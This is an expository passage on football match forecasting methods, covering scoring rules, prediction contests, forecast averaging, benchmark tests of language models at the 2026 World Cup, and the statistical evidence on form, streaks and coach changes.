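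SHAP and the other rankings describe how a fitted model uses its features, while ablation with refitting measures how much worse the forecast becomes without them. *Structural pressure networks and the collective resolution of high-pressing sequences in football* (2026), a study of how teams pursue the ball, ranks features with SHAP, then separately fits a second model without 17 of them and compares the two models' log losses. It resamples whole matches to get confidence intervals, because events in the same match are not independent.

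### Correlating with wins and improving a forecast

Almost any measure of team quality correlates with winning, but a feature is useful in a forecast only if it adds information that the rating doesn't contain. In a linear model of goal difference that already includes the rating, the extra share of variance that a feature explains is (f − cr)² / (1 − c²), where f and r are the correlations of the feature and the rating with goal difference, and c is the correlation between the feature and the rating.

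Suppose the rating has a correlation of 0.40 with goal difference, so it explains 16% of the variance by itself. The other values in this table are also assumptions:

| Feature | Correlation with goal difference | Correlation with rating | Variance explained alone | Variance added to rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points per match | 0.35 | 0.85 | 12.3% | 0.04% |
| Rest time | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% |

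Points per match explains far more than rest time when each is used alone, but rest time adds about seven times as much as points per match when each is combined with the rating. This result depends heavily on how closely points per match correlates with the rating. If that correlation were 0.70 instead of 0.85, points per match would add about 1%.

A fair test of a feature starts with a model that already includes a good team rating. The researcher fits the model with and without the feature, then compares the two versions' predictions for each later match.

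Heino and Sillanpää ran this kind of test on some of the ideas of Asimakopoulos and Goddard. They started with their separate home and away Elo ratings and tested adding variables for distance, cup matches and fixture congestion. The selection procedure kept only distance and whether one of the teams had a European match in the next five days. Both coefficients were statistically significant (p = 0.017 and p = 0.006) in a fit to about 5,300 matches. In an even match, the home team's chance of winning was about 5 percentage points higher if it alone had an upcoming European match, probably because clubs in European competitions are better than their ratings suggest.

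Yet over the 2,364 test matches, the two variables improved RPS only from 0.1950 to 0.1946 (p = 0.19). Matches in which just one team had a European fixture coming up were rare, and the effect of distance was small. The variables may still be useful, since reliably detecting a true gain of this size would take about 11,000 matches, or 29 Premier League seasons.

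## Prediction contests and large comparisons of methods

A researcher who tests a new method usually also picks the leagues, the seasons and the methods to compare it with, and each choice can make the new method look better than it is. Contests avoid this by giving every entrant the same matches and collecting the forecasts before kickoff, but each contest has covered only a few hundred matches. Comparisons on past matches lack that safeguard, but they can be large enough to measure very small differences between methods.

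### The 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge

Entrants in the 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge received the 216,743 results in the Open International Soccer Database and had to give probabilities for 206 later league matches. The organisers ranked the entries by RPS. These were the leading scores:

| Entry | Method | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| Berrar and colleagues | Nearest neighbours on ratings | 0.2054 |
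| Hubáček and colleagues | Boosted trees on pi-ratings and other features | 0.2063 |
| Constantinou | Pi-ratings and a Bayesian network | 0.2083 |
| Tsokos and colleagues | Bradley–Terry model with team features | 0.2087 |

The organisers' entry came first but was outside the official ranking, so Hubáček and colleagues won the contest. The top three entries all used ratings, while Tsokos and colleagues relied mainly on the teams' points and goal differences.

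The 206 matches are too few to show which method was best. Each entry's average RPS has a standard error of about 0.009, nearly three times the gap between first and fourth. Comparing two entries on the same matches removes much of that noise. If the two differed as much as the Elo and combined forecasts that Csurilla and Csató compared in European cups, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.0025. The gap between first and second (0.0009) is about a third of that, and the gap between first and fourth (0.0033) is 1.3 times it. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.0009 would take about 13,000 matches.

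Researchers kept using the contest data after the contest ended. The organisers reached an RPS of 0.2023 with boosted trees on the same kind of ratings. In *Deep learning for football outcomes prediction based on football rating system*, Razali and colleagues (2022) fed pi-ratings into TabNet, a deep neural network for tabular data, and reported 0.1956. Razali and other co-authors reported 0.1925 with CatBoost, a version of boosted trees.

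These later scores deserve less weight than the contest entries, because anyone who already knows the match results can try many settings and report the best. If ten equally good methods differed from one another as much as in the calculation above, then over 206 matches luck alone would make the best of them look about 0.003 better than the average one. That could explain the organisers' later gain. The CatBoost gain of 0.013 over the best contest entry is too large to explain this way. But it is also more than twice the margin by which bookmakers beat the organisers' best model in 2023, so an easier set of test matches or a leak of later information seems more likely than a method that much better.

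### The 2023 Challenge

In the second contest, entrants forecast the exact score of each match and the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. They had to submit their forecasts by 13 April 2023 for matches between 14 and 30 April, so the forecasts for the last matches were more than two weeks old at kickoff. Rescheduling cut the list from 736 matches to 714, which came from 43 leagues in 27 countries. Entrants could use any public data, but Berrar and colleagues, who organised both contests, built their own models from past scores alone.

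The table shows part of the ranking for the second task. The full ranking of 28 forecasts includes several reference forecasts and the organisers' own models, some of which they finished after the deadline.

| Rank | Forecast | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average bookmaker odds | 0.2063 |
| 4 | Neural network, six features | 0.2113 |
| 6 | Nearest neighbours, six features | 0.2117 |
| 13 | Ordinal forest, 18 features | 0.2150 |
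| 14 | Naive Bayes, best three features | 0.2155 |
| 21 | Teams' records this season | 0.2199 |
| 24 | League frequencies, all seasons | 0.2238 |
| 28 | Naive Bayes, 18 features | 0.2689 |

The bookmakers came first, beating the neural network by 0.0050 in RPS. For most matches, the organisers averaged the odds of at least ten bookmakers and then removed the margin. The lead is between two and four standard errors, depending on how much the two sets of forecasts differed, so it is probably not due to chance. Compared with league frequencies, the odds improved RPS by 0.0175 and the network by 0.0125, about 70% as much. The organisers found this encouraging because they had expected bookmakers, who know far more about each match, to win by more.

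Forecasts based on the teams' records did little better than forecasts based on how often home wins, draws and away wins occur in the league. The records method averages the share of matches the home team has won this season with the share the away team has lost, and does the same for draws and away wins. When Liverpool hosted Nottingham Forest, it gave Liverpool a 45% chance of winning, while the betting odds implied 81%. The method ignores the venue, and averaging the two shares keeps most forecasts moderate even when a strong team meets a weak one.

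The worst forecast came from a naive Bayes model with 18 overlapping features, and it shows how extra features can do harm. Naive Bayes treats every feature as separate evidence and multiplies their effects. Suppose a good recent record makes a home win 1.5 times as likely relative to an away win. With three nearly identical measures of that record, the model multiplies by 1.5 three times, making a home win 3.4 times as likely relative to an away win. The 18 features made the model's forecasts so overconfident that they scored worse than equal probabilities would. The organisers then tried all 816 combinations of three features and kept the one that did best on earlier matches, which lowered the RPS to 0.2155.

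The organisers had expected the ordinal forest, a large set of decision trees designed for ordered results, to perform better. They suggest that the way they ordered exact scores may have hurt its performance, since there is no clear way to decide whether 0–3 or 2–5 is the heavier defeat. Their best models were simpler and used only six features, which summarised the teams' past matches without separating home from away.

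### Why simple averages beat the bookmakers on exact scores

In the exact-score task, the bookmakers came 14th of 26. Entrants had to predict whole numbers of goals, and the organisers ranked them by root-mean-square error (RMSE). For each match, the organisers added the squared errors in home and away goals. They then averaged these sums over all matches and took the square root, so a lower RMSE is better.

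| Rank | Forecast of the exact score | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearest neighbours | 1.623 |
| 7 | Teams' average goals, all seasons | 1.665 |
| 8 | Teams' average goals, this season | 1.668 |
| 9 | League's average goals, this season | 1.676 |
| 14 | Score with the lowest bookmaker odds | 1.743 |

The league average predicts the same score for every match in a league. In the Premier League, home teams had averaged 1.62 goals that season and away teams 1.13, so it predicted 2–1 every time. Even this did better than the bookmakers' most likely scores. Berrar and colleagues write that the reason is hard to identify, but a likely one is the scoring rule, since the most likely score isn't the one with the smallest expected squared error.

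Under a Poisson distribution, the most likely number of goals is the scoring rate rounded down, while the whole number with the smallest squared error is the rate rounded to the nearest integer. Take the earlier match with scoring rates of 1.6 and 1.1. The most likely score is 1–1, but 2–1 has the smaller expected squared error:

- For 1–1: 1.6 + 1.1 + 0.6² + 0.1² = 3.07, an RMSE of 1.75
- For 2–1: 1.6 + 1.1 + 0.4² + 0.1² = 2.87, an RMSE of 1.69

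The first two numbers in each line are the variances of the goals, which no forecast can remove. Rounding down can add much more error than in these examples. With scoring rates of 1.9 and 0.8, predicting the most likely score, 1–0, gives an RMSE of 2.04, while predicting 2–1 gives 1.66. The bookmakers may therefore have known the most about these matches and still lost, because the organisers converted their odds into the most likely score, while RMSE favours scores close to the expected goals. Converting the odds into scoring rates and rounding those would have been a fairer test.

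Skill can make little difference in this task. If matches average 2.7 goals, the same arithmetic gives an expected RMSE of √2.7, or 1.64, even for a forecaster who knew every scoring rate exactly and could submit fractions. The winning entry did slightly better than that using whole numbers, so the scores in those two weeks must have been a little easier to predict than usual.

### Nine models on 91,155 matches

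Hubáček compared nine models that use only past scores, including Poisson and Weibull goal models, Elo and pi-ratings. Over 91,155 matches, their RPS ranged from 0.2101 to 0.2134. The best seven were within 0.0004 of one another.

The full range, 0.0033, equals the gap between first and fourth in the 2017 contest. That gap could easily be luck, because the contest had only 206 matches. This comparison has 91,155, which puts the standard error of a difference at around 0.0001, so the weakest models really were worse. The 0.0004 separating the best seven may also be partly real, but it is only about 2% of a typical model's improvement over long-run frequencies, so a forecaster who has only past scores can choose among them for convenience.

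The best method also depended on the time of year, with ratings forecasting better early in a season and goal models better late. This may be because ratings usually adapt faster, while a goal model gives last season's matches substantial weight for months. Quick updates should help in autumn, when clubs have new players and managers. By spring, squads have settled, and drawing on older matches reduces the effect of luck.

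Such a pattern matters for contests because both Challenges took place around April, and a method that does well then may not be the best in September.

### Elo, Glicko and goal models on 311,152 matches

Shelopugin and Sirotkin's November 2026 comparison is larger still and includes international club matches. They again calculate log loss as the average over three yes-or-no forecasts.

| Method | All 311,152 matches | 301,671 domestic | 9,481 international |
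|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.5911 | 0.5909 | 0.5980 |
| Boosted trees, independent Poisson goals | 0.5839 | 0.5845 | 0.5635 |
| Boosted trees, Dixon–Coles correction | 0.5836 | 0.5843 | 0.5639 |
| Boosted trees, score-dependent goals | 0.5836 | 0.5842 | 0.5633 |
| Modified Glicko | 0.5836 | 0.5845 | 0.5550 |
| Average of Glicko and score-dependent goals | 0.5803 | 0.5811 | 0.5545 |

By this measure, long-run frequencies would score about 0.621. Elo improves on that score by 0.030, and the much more elaborate Glicko and goal models improve on it by about 0.037, so plain Elo achieves roughly four-fifths of their improvement.

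In domestic matches, the difference between Glicko and the goal models is too small to detect, even with 300,000 matches. The 95% interval for the difference between Glicko and the score-dependent model runs from −0.0001 to 0.0008. In international matches, Glicko is clearly better, by 0.0083 (0.0054 to 0.0113). The boosted trees learn mainly from each team's recent goals, mostly scored against clubs from its own league, so they estimate that league's strength poorly.

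The advantage over Elo needs some caution because Elo had only three adjustable settings, while Shelopugin and Sirotkin estimated the Glicko model's parameters for each league and gave the trees 52 features. Hubáček's Elo was also close to the best models, so a version of Elo that converts ratings to probabilities better might narrow the gap.

### Why averaging two forecasts helps

The best domestic forecast was the simple average of two equally good forecasts. Its log loss was 0.0035 lower than Glicko's (95% interval 0.0032 to 0.0037), an improvement more than ten times as large as the one from the Dixon–Coles correction.

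The Brier score shows exactly where this gain comes from. For any two forecasts and any result:

- Brier score of the average forecast = average of the two Brier scores − D/4

Here D is the sum of the squared differences between the two forecasts' probabilities. Suppose one forecast is (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), the other is (0.40, 0.25, 0.35), and the home team wins. Their Brier scores are 0.245 and 0.545, which average 0.395. Averaging the two forecasts gives (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), which scores 0.375. The difference of 0.020 is a quarter of D, which is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

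An average can therefore never score worse than the mean of its members, and it gains more when they disagree more. That doesn't guarantee that it beats the better one. For that, the gap between their scores has to be smaller than D/2. Shelopugin and Sirotkin's scores illustrate both cases:

| Brier score | Domestic | International |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Glicko | 0.5981 | 0.5607 |
| Score-dependent goals | 0.5981 | 0.5714 |
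| Mean of the two scores | 0.5981 | 0.5660 |
| Gain from disagreement, D/4 | 0.0039 | 0.0059 |
| Average forecast | 0.5942 | 0.5602 |

In domestic matches the two methods were equally good, and averaging them improved on both by 0.0039. In international matches their forecasts differed more, but the goal model was so much worse than Glicko that the average was barely better than Glicko alone. A forecaster could give the goal model less weight in international matches.

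The domestic gain also shows that two forecasts can be equally accurate on average and still disagree widely about individual matches. If they agree on the draw, a D of 0.0155 means that their home-win probabilities typically differ by about nine percentage points.

The two methods' forecasts differ because the Glicko rating summarises a club's whole history and its opponents' strength, while the trees use the goals in its last 5 to 30 matches. Averaging the forecasts therefore partly corrects the errors of each method. Averaging two goal models that use the same scoring rates would hardly improve the forecasts, because they are nearly identical.

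A single model with both kinds of information, like the leading entries in the 2017 contest, might do as well as averaging separate forecasts. Shelopugin and Sirotkin's trees had no rating among their features, so their comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from averaging or from using more information. In the European cups, Csurilla and Csató found that averaging separate Elo and squad-value forecasts did slightly better than one model with both, but 600 matches were too few to confirm the difference.

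### Language models at the 2026 World Cup

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can forecast a match without a purpose-built football model. Testing them on old matches is risky because their training text may include the results. Several groups therefore collected their forecasts before each kickoff at the 2026 World Cup, which had 104 matches.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) is the most controlled of these tests. The researchers gave seven models only basic details of each match, such as the teams, stage and venue. They varied whether the model could search the web, whether it had to give a score or probabilities first, and whether it forecast before the stage began, 24 hours before kickoff or 2 hours before. Each model made 12 forecasts per match, and the seven models made 8,736 in total.

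Web search had the clearest effect. It improved the average Brier score a day before kickoff from 0.535 to 0.512, a difference of 0.023 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.040). Even without search, the models did far better than a forecast that gives every result equal probability, which scores 0.667. The order of the questions made no measurable difference. With search, waiting until 2 hours before kickoff improved the score by only another 0.002.

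Some of the gain from search may have come from reading bookmaker odds. With search, the models' written explanations mentioned odds or betting markets 60 percentage points more often than without it, recent form 68 points more often, and injuries or line-ups 53 points more often. These explanations don't show what changed a forecast. A model that finds the odds can largely repeat them, so the test doesn't measure how well it would forecast from team news alone.

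*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems and found no reliable gain from search, which seems to contradict the result of Schröder and colleagues. But its models without search were given squads, recent form, statistics, news and available odds, while those of Schröder and colleagues were given almost nothing. The two findings are compatible if current information helps and it matters little whether the model finds it or the researcher supplies it. *WorldCupArena* also compared systems on an overall score that included line-ups, cards and match statistics as well as match results.

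### How language models compare with the odds

Two more studies compared language models with odds. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four models with web access for probabilities about 24 hours before each match. In *WorldCup Arena*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six models to name a single result. The table shows the range from the weakest to the strongest model in each study.

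| Study | Models | Measure | Language models | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schröder and colleagues, 2 hours before, with search | 7 | Brier score | 0.529 to 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Ding and colleagues | 4 | Brier score | 0.483 to 0.471 | 0.469 |
| Wang, Bian and colleagues | 6 | Accuracy | 61.5% to 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Wang, Gui and colleagues | 13 | Accuracy | 58.6% to 70.7% | 68.3% |

The best models were about level with the odds. In Schröder and colleagues' study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beat the closing odds by 0.001 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.008), which is no evidence of a real advantage. It was also the best of seven models, so luck probably helped it. In the last row, the systems and the bookmaker did not all cover the same matches, so the 2.4-percentage-point lead means little.

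The Brier scores in the first two rows aren't comparable. Both studies covered all 104 matches, but the odds have a score of 0.498 in one and 0.469 in the other. The bookmakers' favourite won 63.5% of matches in the first and 68.3% in the second, a difference of five matches. The studies used different odds, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Their records of the match results may also differ, since studies of this tournament report different numbers of draws. Wang, Bian and colleagues counted 27, while the draw rate of 27.9% reported by Schröder and colleagues corresponds to 29. Such errors could easily arise in matches that went to extra time.

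These figures aren't comparable with league results either. The closing odds had an RPS of 0.150 at the World Cup, against 0.206 for bookmakers in the 2023 Challenge. The World Cup had more one-sided matches, which are easier to forecast.

The models mostly reproduced the odds. Ding and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between each model's probability of a win for the first-named team and the probability implied by the odds. All four models picked the same result in 92% of matches. Only 12% of Gemini's explanations mentioned the betting market, but its forecasts were still close to the odds. In Wang, Bian and colleagues' study, the models picked the bookmakers' favourite in 86% to 90% of matches.

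Those six models predicted between 8 and 14 draws each, far fewer than occurred. Wang, Bian and colleagues call this excessive caution, but scoring by accuracy encourages models to predict few draws. The probabilities in the study by Schröder and colleagues are a better guide to whether models underestimate draws. The average predicted probability of a draw there was 24.7%, which is 3.2 percentage points below the actual rate and well within random variation for 104 matches.

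### Combining language models

Averaging helped language models less than it helped Glicko and the boosted trees. The average of the seven models that Schröder and colleagues tested did better than four of them and worse than three, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In the study by Wang, Bian and colleagues, a majority vote was right in 65.4% of matches, compared with a mean of 63.9% for the six models, a difference of less than two matches.

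Researchers usually attribute this to the similarity of the forecasts, which had an average correlation of 0.943 in the study by Schröder and colleagues, but it is also partly due to differences in the models' quality. Averaging the seven language models improved on their mean Brier score by 0.0047, slightly more than the 0.0039 gained by averaging Glicko and the score-dependent model. The average of the two football models beat both because they were equally good, whereas the weaker language models worsened the average of the seven. The sample of 104 matches was also far too small to confirm a gain of this size.

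Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026), in *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, tried to create more varied forecasts by giving copies of one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, different roles. One copy analysed statistics, another read team news, a third criticised their forecasts, and a fourth combined everything. Each forecasting copy had to give three likely scores and their probabilities for each of the last 56 matches.

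On a scale that rewards near misses, the combined forecast earned 1.030 points per match, the news specialist 1.066 and the odds 1.033. Each average has a standard error of about 0.08, so the differences are too small to rank the three. The two specialists chose at least two of the same three scores in 50 of the 56 matches. Their separate instructions didn't produce very different forecasts, so the last copy had little to combine. Varghese and colleagues told the model not to use odds, but they didn't block it from finding them.

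### Whole tournaments, leagues and newer models

Some rankings of language models do not measure how well the models forecast single matches. In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) asked ten assistants for one forecast of the whole tournament before it began. The assistants correctly predicted the results of 42 to 46 of the 72 group matches (58% to 64%). Luck could easily explain the four-match gap between the best and the worst.

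The overall ranking depended almost entirely on the knockout rounds, where scores ranged from 0 to 242 points. GPT-5.5 Thinking won with 744 points and was the only assistant to name Spain as champion, but it was one of six that got only 42 group results right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the most right, 46, and finished sixth. Knockout points accumulate along a predicted path, so one early mistake can lose a forecaster points in several rounds. The assistants gave one confidence value per match instead of three probabilities, and Shianifar and Faiud included no bookmaker forecast, so we can't tell from their test how the assistants compare with the odds.

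All these studies used models available by the middle of 2026, and newer ones have appeared since. More capable models may find and weigh information better, but football limits how far any forecaster can improve. The World Cup results give little reason to expect a large advantage over the odds.

League matches would provide a better test. Schröder and colleagues planned to extend their comparison to La Liga, the Premier League and the Bundesliga from August 2026. Together they play 1,066 matches a season, ten times as many as the World Cup. If forecasts differ from the odds as much as Gemini's did, a full season would cut the standard error of the difference in Brier score from about 0.0036 to 0.0011. That would usually be enough to detect a true advantage of 0.003.

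## Recent form and league standing

Recent form is easy to look up before a match, but luck has a large effect on results over a few matches, and a good team rating already includes those results.

### How forecasters measure form and standing

A form feature summarises a team's last few matches, often five or six. It can be the points or goals from those matches, or the length of the current streak, such as three wins in a row. A weighted average needs no fixed cut-off because older matches count for less. If each match counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it, the last five carry 67% of the weight.

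Standing features describe the season so far, through league position, points per match and goal difference. Many models add last season's points. Because leagues differ in size, Berrar and colleagues convert position R among N teams to (N − R)/(N − 1), which is 1 for the top team and 0 for the bottom one. Their data give these values for Manchester City and Liverpool before they met on 1 April 2023:

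| Feature | Manchester City | Liverpool |
|---|---|---|
| Points, last five matches | 13 | 10 |
| Goal difference per match, last five | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Winning streak | 3 | 0 |
| League position | 2nd | 7th |
| Position, rescaled | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Goal difference per match, this season | +1.6 | +0.7 |

Liverpool had a better recent goal difference than Manchester City only because of a 7–0 win over Manchester United. City beat Liverpool 4–1, but one result can't show which feature was the best predictor.

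### How much of a five-match total is luck

The spread between teams' average points per match narrows as they play more matches, because luck cancels out and leaves differences in strength. Heuer and Rubner (2008), in *Fitness, chance, and myths*, used this to separate luck from strength in Germany's Bundesliga from 1987–88 onwards. The variance of teams' average points per match over N matches was about 0.08 + 1.7/N. The 0.08 reflects strength, and the 1.7/N term is mainly luck and the opponents a team happened to face.

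Over five matches, the second term is 0.34, so strength accounts for only 0.08/(0.08 + 0.34), or 19%, of the variation between teams. In a five-match points total, strength contributes a standard deviation of 1.4 points and everything else contributes 2.9.

Suppose one team took 12 points from its last five matches and another took 3, in a league where teams average 1.37 points per match. If nothing else is known about them, the best estimates of their expected points per match keep 19% of each team's distance from the average, which gives 1.57 for the first team and 1.22 for the second. The first team took nine more points over the last five matches, but is expected to take only 1.7 more over the next five. There is about a 17% chance that the team with 3 points is the better one. This movement towards the average after an extreme record is called regression to the mean.

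### Why goal difference predicts better than points

Goal difference includes winning margins, which points ignore. Heuer and Rubner found a correlation of 0.55 between a team's goal difference in the first and second halves of a season, compared with 0.49 for points. The gap of 0.06 has a standard error of 0.015. First-half goal difference also predicted second-half points better than first-half points did, and combining the two hardly improved the prediction over goal difference alone.

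Their formulas give the share of the variation between teams that reflects strength:

| Matches played | Points | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 26% |
| 10 | 32% | 42% |
| 17 | 44% | 55% |
| 34 | 62% | 71% |

*Seasonal Linear Predictivity in National Football Championships* (Jurman, 2019) seems to contradict this, but its comparison doesn't test whether points or goals better predict the remaining matches. Jurman forecast final points totals with ten rounds left, using 9,386 team-seasons from 22 European divisions. Extending a straight line through each team's points so far gave an average error of 4.4 points, while a formula using goals scored and conceded gave 6.9. However, the formula recalculates the whole season's points from goals and ignores the points a team already has.

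### Why long windows work best

Berrar and colleagues tried averages over every window from 9 to 100 matches, separately for each league. In England's top division, the best window was 60 matches when judged by correlation with goal difference and 42 to 44 when judged by nearest-neighbour forecasts. Across leagues the average was about 50, ten times the length of a five-match form table. Windows this long can reach back several years. The 50 top-division matches before Watford's last game of 2021–22 include some from 2019–20, because the club spent 2020–21 in the second division.

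Old matches remain useful because team strength changes little during a season. When Heuer and Rubner divided seasons into quarters, goal difference in the first quarter correlated as strongly with the last quarter as with the second. The correlation dropped over the summer break. In the later *Towards the perfect prediction of soccer matches* (2012), they estimated a correlation of 0.87 between a team's strength in one season and the next.

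Jurman also simulated seasons in which a team's chances never changed. In these seasons, the straight line was off by 4.35 points on average, almost the same as the 4.43 for real teams. A more flexible time-series model was half a point more accurate than the line on the real data, which Jurman took as evidence that teams' progress isn't quite linear, but it had the same advantage in the simulated seasons.

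In some real seasons, a team's results change sharply partway through. Barcelona earned about 1.3 points per match in the first half of 2003–04 and 2.5 in the second. But with so many team-seasons, luck alone would produce a few dozen swings that large.

These figures also show why the exact window matters little once it is long. At midseason, a simple average of goal difference over the last 5 matches captures 26% of the variation in current strength. The share rises to 55% with 17 matches, 65% with 34 and 68% with 51. The gains are so small by then that chance can easily change which window performs best, which may be why the best window ranged from 13 to 100 matches across leagues. Goal models that halve a match's weight after about a year use a similar amount of data but still give recent matches more weight.

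### Early tables need last season's data

For a club that stays in the same division, last season's goal difference explains 54% (0.87² × 0.71) of the variation in current strength. The new season's goal difference takes about 16 matches to explain as much.

Suppose a club finished last season with a goal difference of +34, or 1.0 per match, and has started this one with −5 from five matches. An estimate based only on this season's table puts the club 0.26 goals per match below average. The best combination of the two seasons gives a weight of 0.14 to this season's goal difference per match and 0.53 to last season's, which puts the club 0.39 goals per match above average. The two weights become about equal only after 17 matches.

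Heuer and Rubner found a similar result using counts of scoring chances. Before the season began, the previous season's chances reduced the typical error in a team's estimated strength from 0.46 to 0.30 goals per match, which is as accurate as an estimate from half of the new season's results. This doesn't work for promoted clubs because they have no comparable record.

### What league position leaves out

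League position shows the order of the teams but not the points gaps between them, and even a large gap does not always mean that the higher team is better. According to Heuer and Rubner, when two clubs finish a season 10 points apart, there is a 24% chance that the lower one is better.

Position and points are also not adjusted for venue or opponents. With the long-run frequencies used earlier, a home team earns 1.61 points on average and an away team 1.13, so a club with three home matches in its last five can expect about half a point more than a club with two. Opponents can matter more, since a team earns about 1.4 fewer points on average if all five are one standard deviation stronger than average. Postponed matches also make the table harder to compare, because some clubs have then played more matches than others.

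Huddersfield Town took seven points from their first three matches of 2017–18 and were 11th at the halfway stage. The model in *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength*, which allows for opponents, already ranked them among the weakest teams after 15 weeks. They earned 22 points in the first half of the season and 15 in the second. Luck alone gives the difference between two half-seasons a standard deviation of about 8 points, so Huddersfield may have been weak all along, although Ley and colleagues call the drop a clear decline.

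### Do streaks matter once strength is known?

Teams on good runs win more often. This could be because of momentum, with winning building confidence and losing damaging it, or because good teams have more good runs. To separate the two explanations, Dobson and Goddard, in *Is there persistence in sequences of consecutive football results?*, studied 81,258 English league matches from 1969–70 to 2008–09. They estimated each team's strength in each season, then simulated the real fixture lists 5,000 times with random results that did not depend on earlier matches.

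| Home team's previous matches | Actual home wins | Simulated | Simulated, effect cut by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 47.7% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| At least 4 wins in a row | 54.9% | 60.3% | 56.1% |
| At least 7 wins in a row | 61.8% | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| At least 4 without a win | 43.3% | 41.5% | 43.6% |
| At least 10 without a win | 39.6% | 35.6% | 39.6% |

Real runs ended sooner than simulated ones, so Dobson and Goddard concluded that a run slightly raises the chance of a reversal. The evidence was strong for winning and winless runs (p < 0.001) and weaker for unbeaten and losing runs (p = 0.056).

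A simpler explanation is that the estimated strengths include each season's luck, so the simulated teams differ more than real teams do and their runs last too long. By Heuer and Rubner's formula, luck makes up about a third of the variation in points over an English season, so the last column reduces the simulated effect of each run by a third as a rough correction. The remaining differences are small and go in both directions, as we would expect if runs had no effect.

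A similar problem affects *The Hot Hand Fallacy Re-examined*, Parsons and Rohde's (2014) study of 1,140 Premier League matches. They first ran 180 tests for unusual sequences, and eight were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about nine. They then compared each team with its own level that season and found that every extra win in a streak cut the odds of winning the next match by 28%. Taken literally, this estimate means that four straight wins would reduce a 50% chance of winning to 21%, which is hard to believe given the English figures above.

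Part of this effect comes from comparing a team with its own season. If a team wins 19 of its 38 matches, any three of those wins leave 16 among the other 35 matches, so its chance of winning the next one is 46%, not 50%, even if the order is random. *Do NHL goalies get hot in the playoffs?* (2021) describes how Miller and Sanjurjo found a bias in the original studies of the "hot hand", the idea that success makes further success more likely. After they corrected it, the same data strongly supported a hot hand. The paper adds that opponents may hide a real effect by defending more closely against a player in form. A correction would bring Parsons and Rohde's estimate closer to zero, though probably not all the way.

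The best evidence for momentum comes from losing streaks. Heuer and Rubner identified 384 cases in which a Bundesliga team lost four matches in a row, and compared the team's next results with its results at least nine matches earlier or later in the same season. Just after the four defeats, the chance of winning was about 30% below its usual level, so a team that normally won 25% of its matches would win about 18%. The effect lasted around six matches. Injuries could cause this as easily as low confidence.

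Teams won less often than usual after four straight wins, perhaps partly because they had just played some of their weaker opponents and would not meet them again until the other half of the season.

The English data give little support for a losing effect that large. Home teams that had lost at least four in a row avoided defeat in 68.6% of matches, compared with 69.3% in the simulation with the same rough correction.

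Small changes in form probably exist, but they are hard to detect. Heuer and Rubner estimate that they are typically 0.17 goals per match and last about seven matches. If a team has beaten its usual level by a full goal per match over five matches, the best estimate of its temporary improvement is only about 0.05 goals, because luck affects those results much more than form does. That improvement would raise its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Form had roughly the same effect in the contest entry by Tsokos and colleagues, which forecast no better than a similar model without form.

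Shelopugin and Sirotkin improved their forecasts by combining recent goals with ratings, but their features covered up to 30 matches, so the gain doesn't show that short runs matter either.

### When one team has little at stake

Late in the season, some clubs can no longer win the title, qualify for Europe or be relegated. Season averages may overrate these clubs against opponents that need to win. This is consistent with the match-importance effect that Asimakopoulos and Goddard found.

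These matches also distort the data, because the poor results in May of a club already safe from relegation count toward its averages in August. Berrar and colleagues considered removing them but decided that finding them by hand would take too long for only a few matches per league.

Mid-table clubs' late-season results are slightly harder to forecast than other teams', but natural variation can explain the difference without assuming that these clubs often ease off. With ten rounds left, Jurman found an average error of 4.54 points for the five teams that finished in the middle, 4.32 for the top five and 4.21 for the bottom five. Average teams' results naturally vary more than those of teams that usually win or usually lose. With typical win and draw rates, this alone would make the error for the middle teams about 5% larger than for the top teams and 11% larger than for the bottom ones.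 The actual differences were 5% and 8%. Incentives may still matter in particular matches.

### New managers and regression to the mean

Clubs usually dismiss a manager after a bad run, when results would probably improve anyway. Heuer, Müller and colleagues (2011), in *Usefulness of Dismissing and Changing the Coach in Professional Soccer*, compare this to a league of dice throwers in which a club dismisses its coach after two 1s in a row. The next throw has an expected value of 3.5 whoever the new coach is.

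One study examined 154 mid-season coach dismissals in the Bundesliga between 1963 and 2009, all with at least ten league matches before and after. It matched each dismissal with about 100 control teams that had a similar goal difference at the same stage of a season. The controls included teams that later changed coach, because excluding them would have removed many of the teams that went on to do badly.

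| Goal difference per match | Before | Next ten matches |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that dismissed their coach | −0.54 | −0.26 |
| Control teams | −0.54 | −0.29 |

The control teams improved almost as much as the teams that changed coach. The difference was 0.030 goals per match, with a standard error of 0.044. In points, it was 0.018 per match, with a 95% interval from a loss of about one point to a gain of one and a half over half a season. The estimate for the most recent 23 seasons was higher, at 0.08 goals per match, but with a standard error of 0.06. These are averages, so some coaching changes may have helped and others done harm. Changing the coach in the summer had no clear effect either.

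*Effects of changing the head coach on soccer team's performance* (2023), a systematic review, describes a before-and-after study of Spain's top two divisions in which results improved briefly after a coaching change and then gradually worsened. The change had no effect over 10 to 20 matches. Without control teams, regression to the mean could explain the short-term gain.

A model that relies too much on form underrates a team after a bad run, so a feature for a new manager can look useful because it corrects part of that error. Giving the last five matches less weight would correct it for every team, including those that kept their manager.

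## Shots, expected goals, squad value and line-ups

Goals are a noisy measure of a team's strength, even over half a season. Shots and scoring chances are more frequent, so luck distorts them less. Transfer values and line-ups can show that a team has changed before it plays a match.

### Why chances reveal strength sooner

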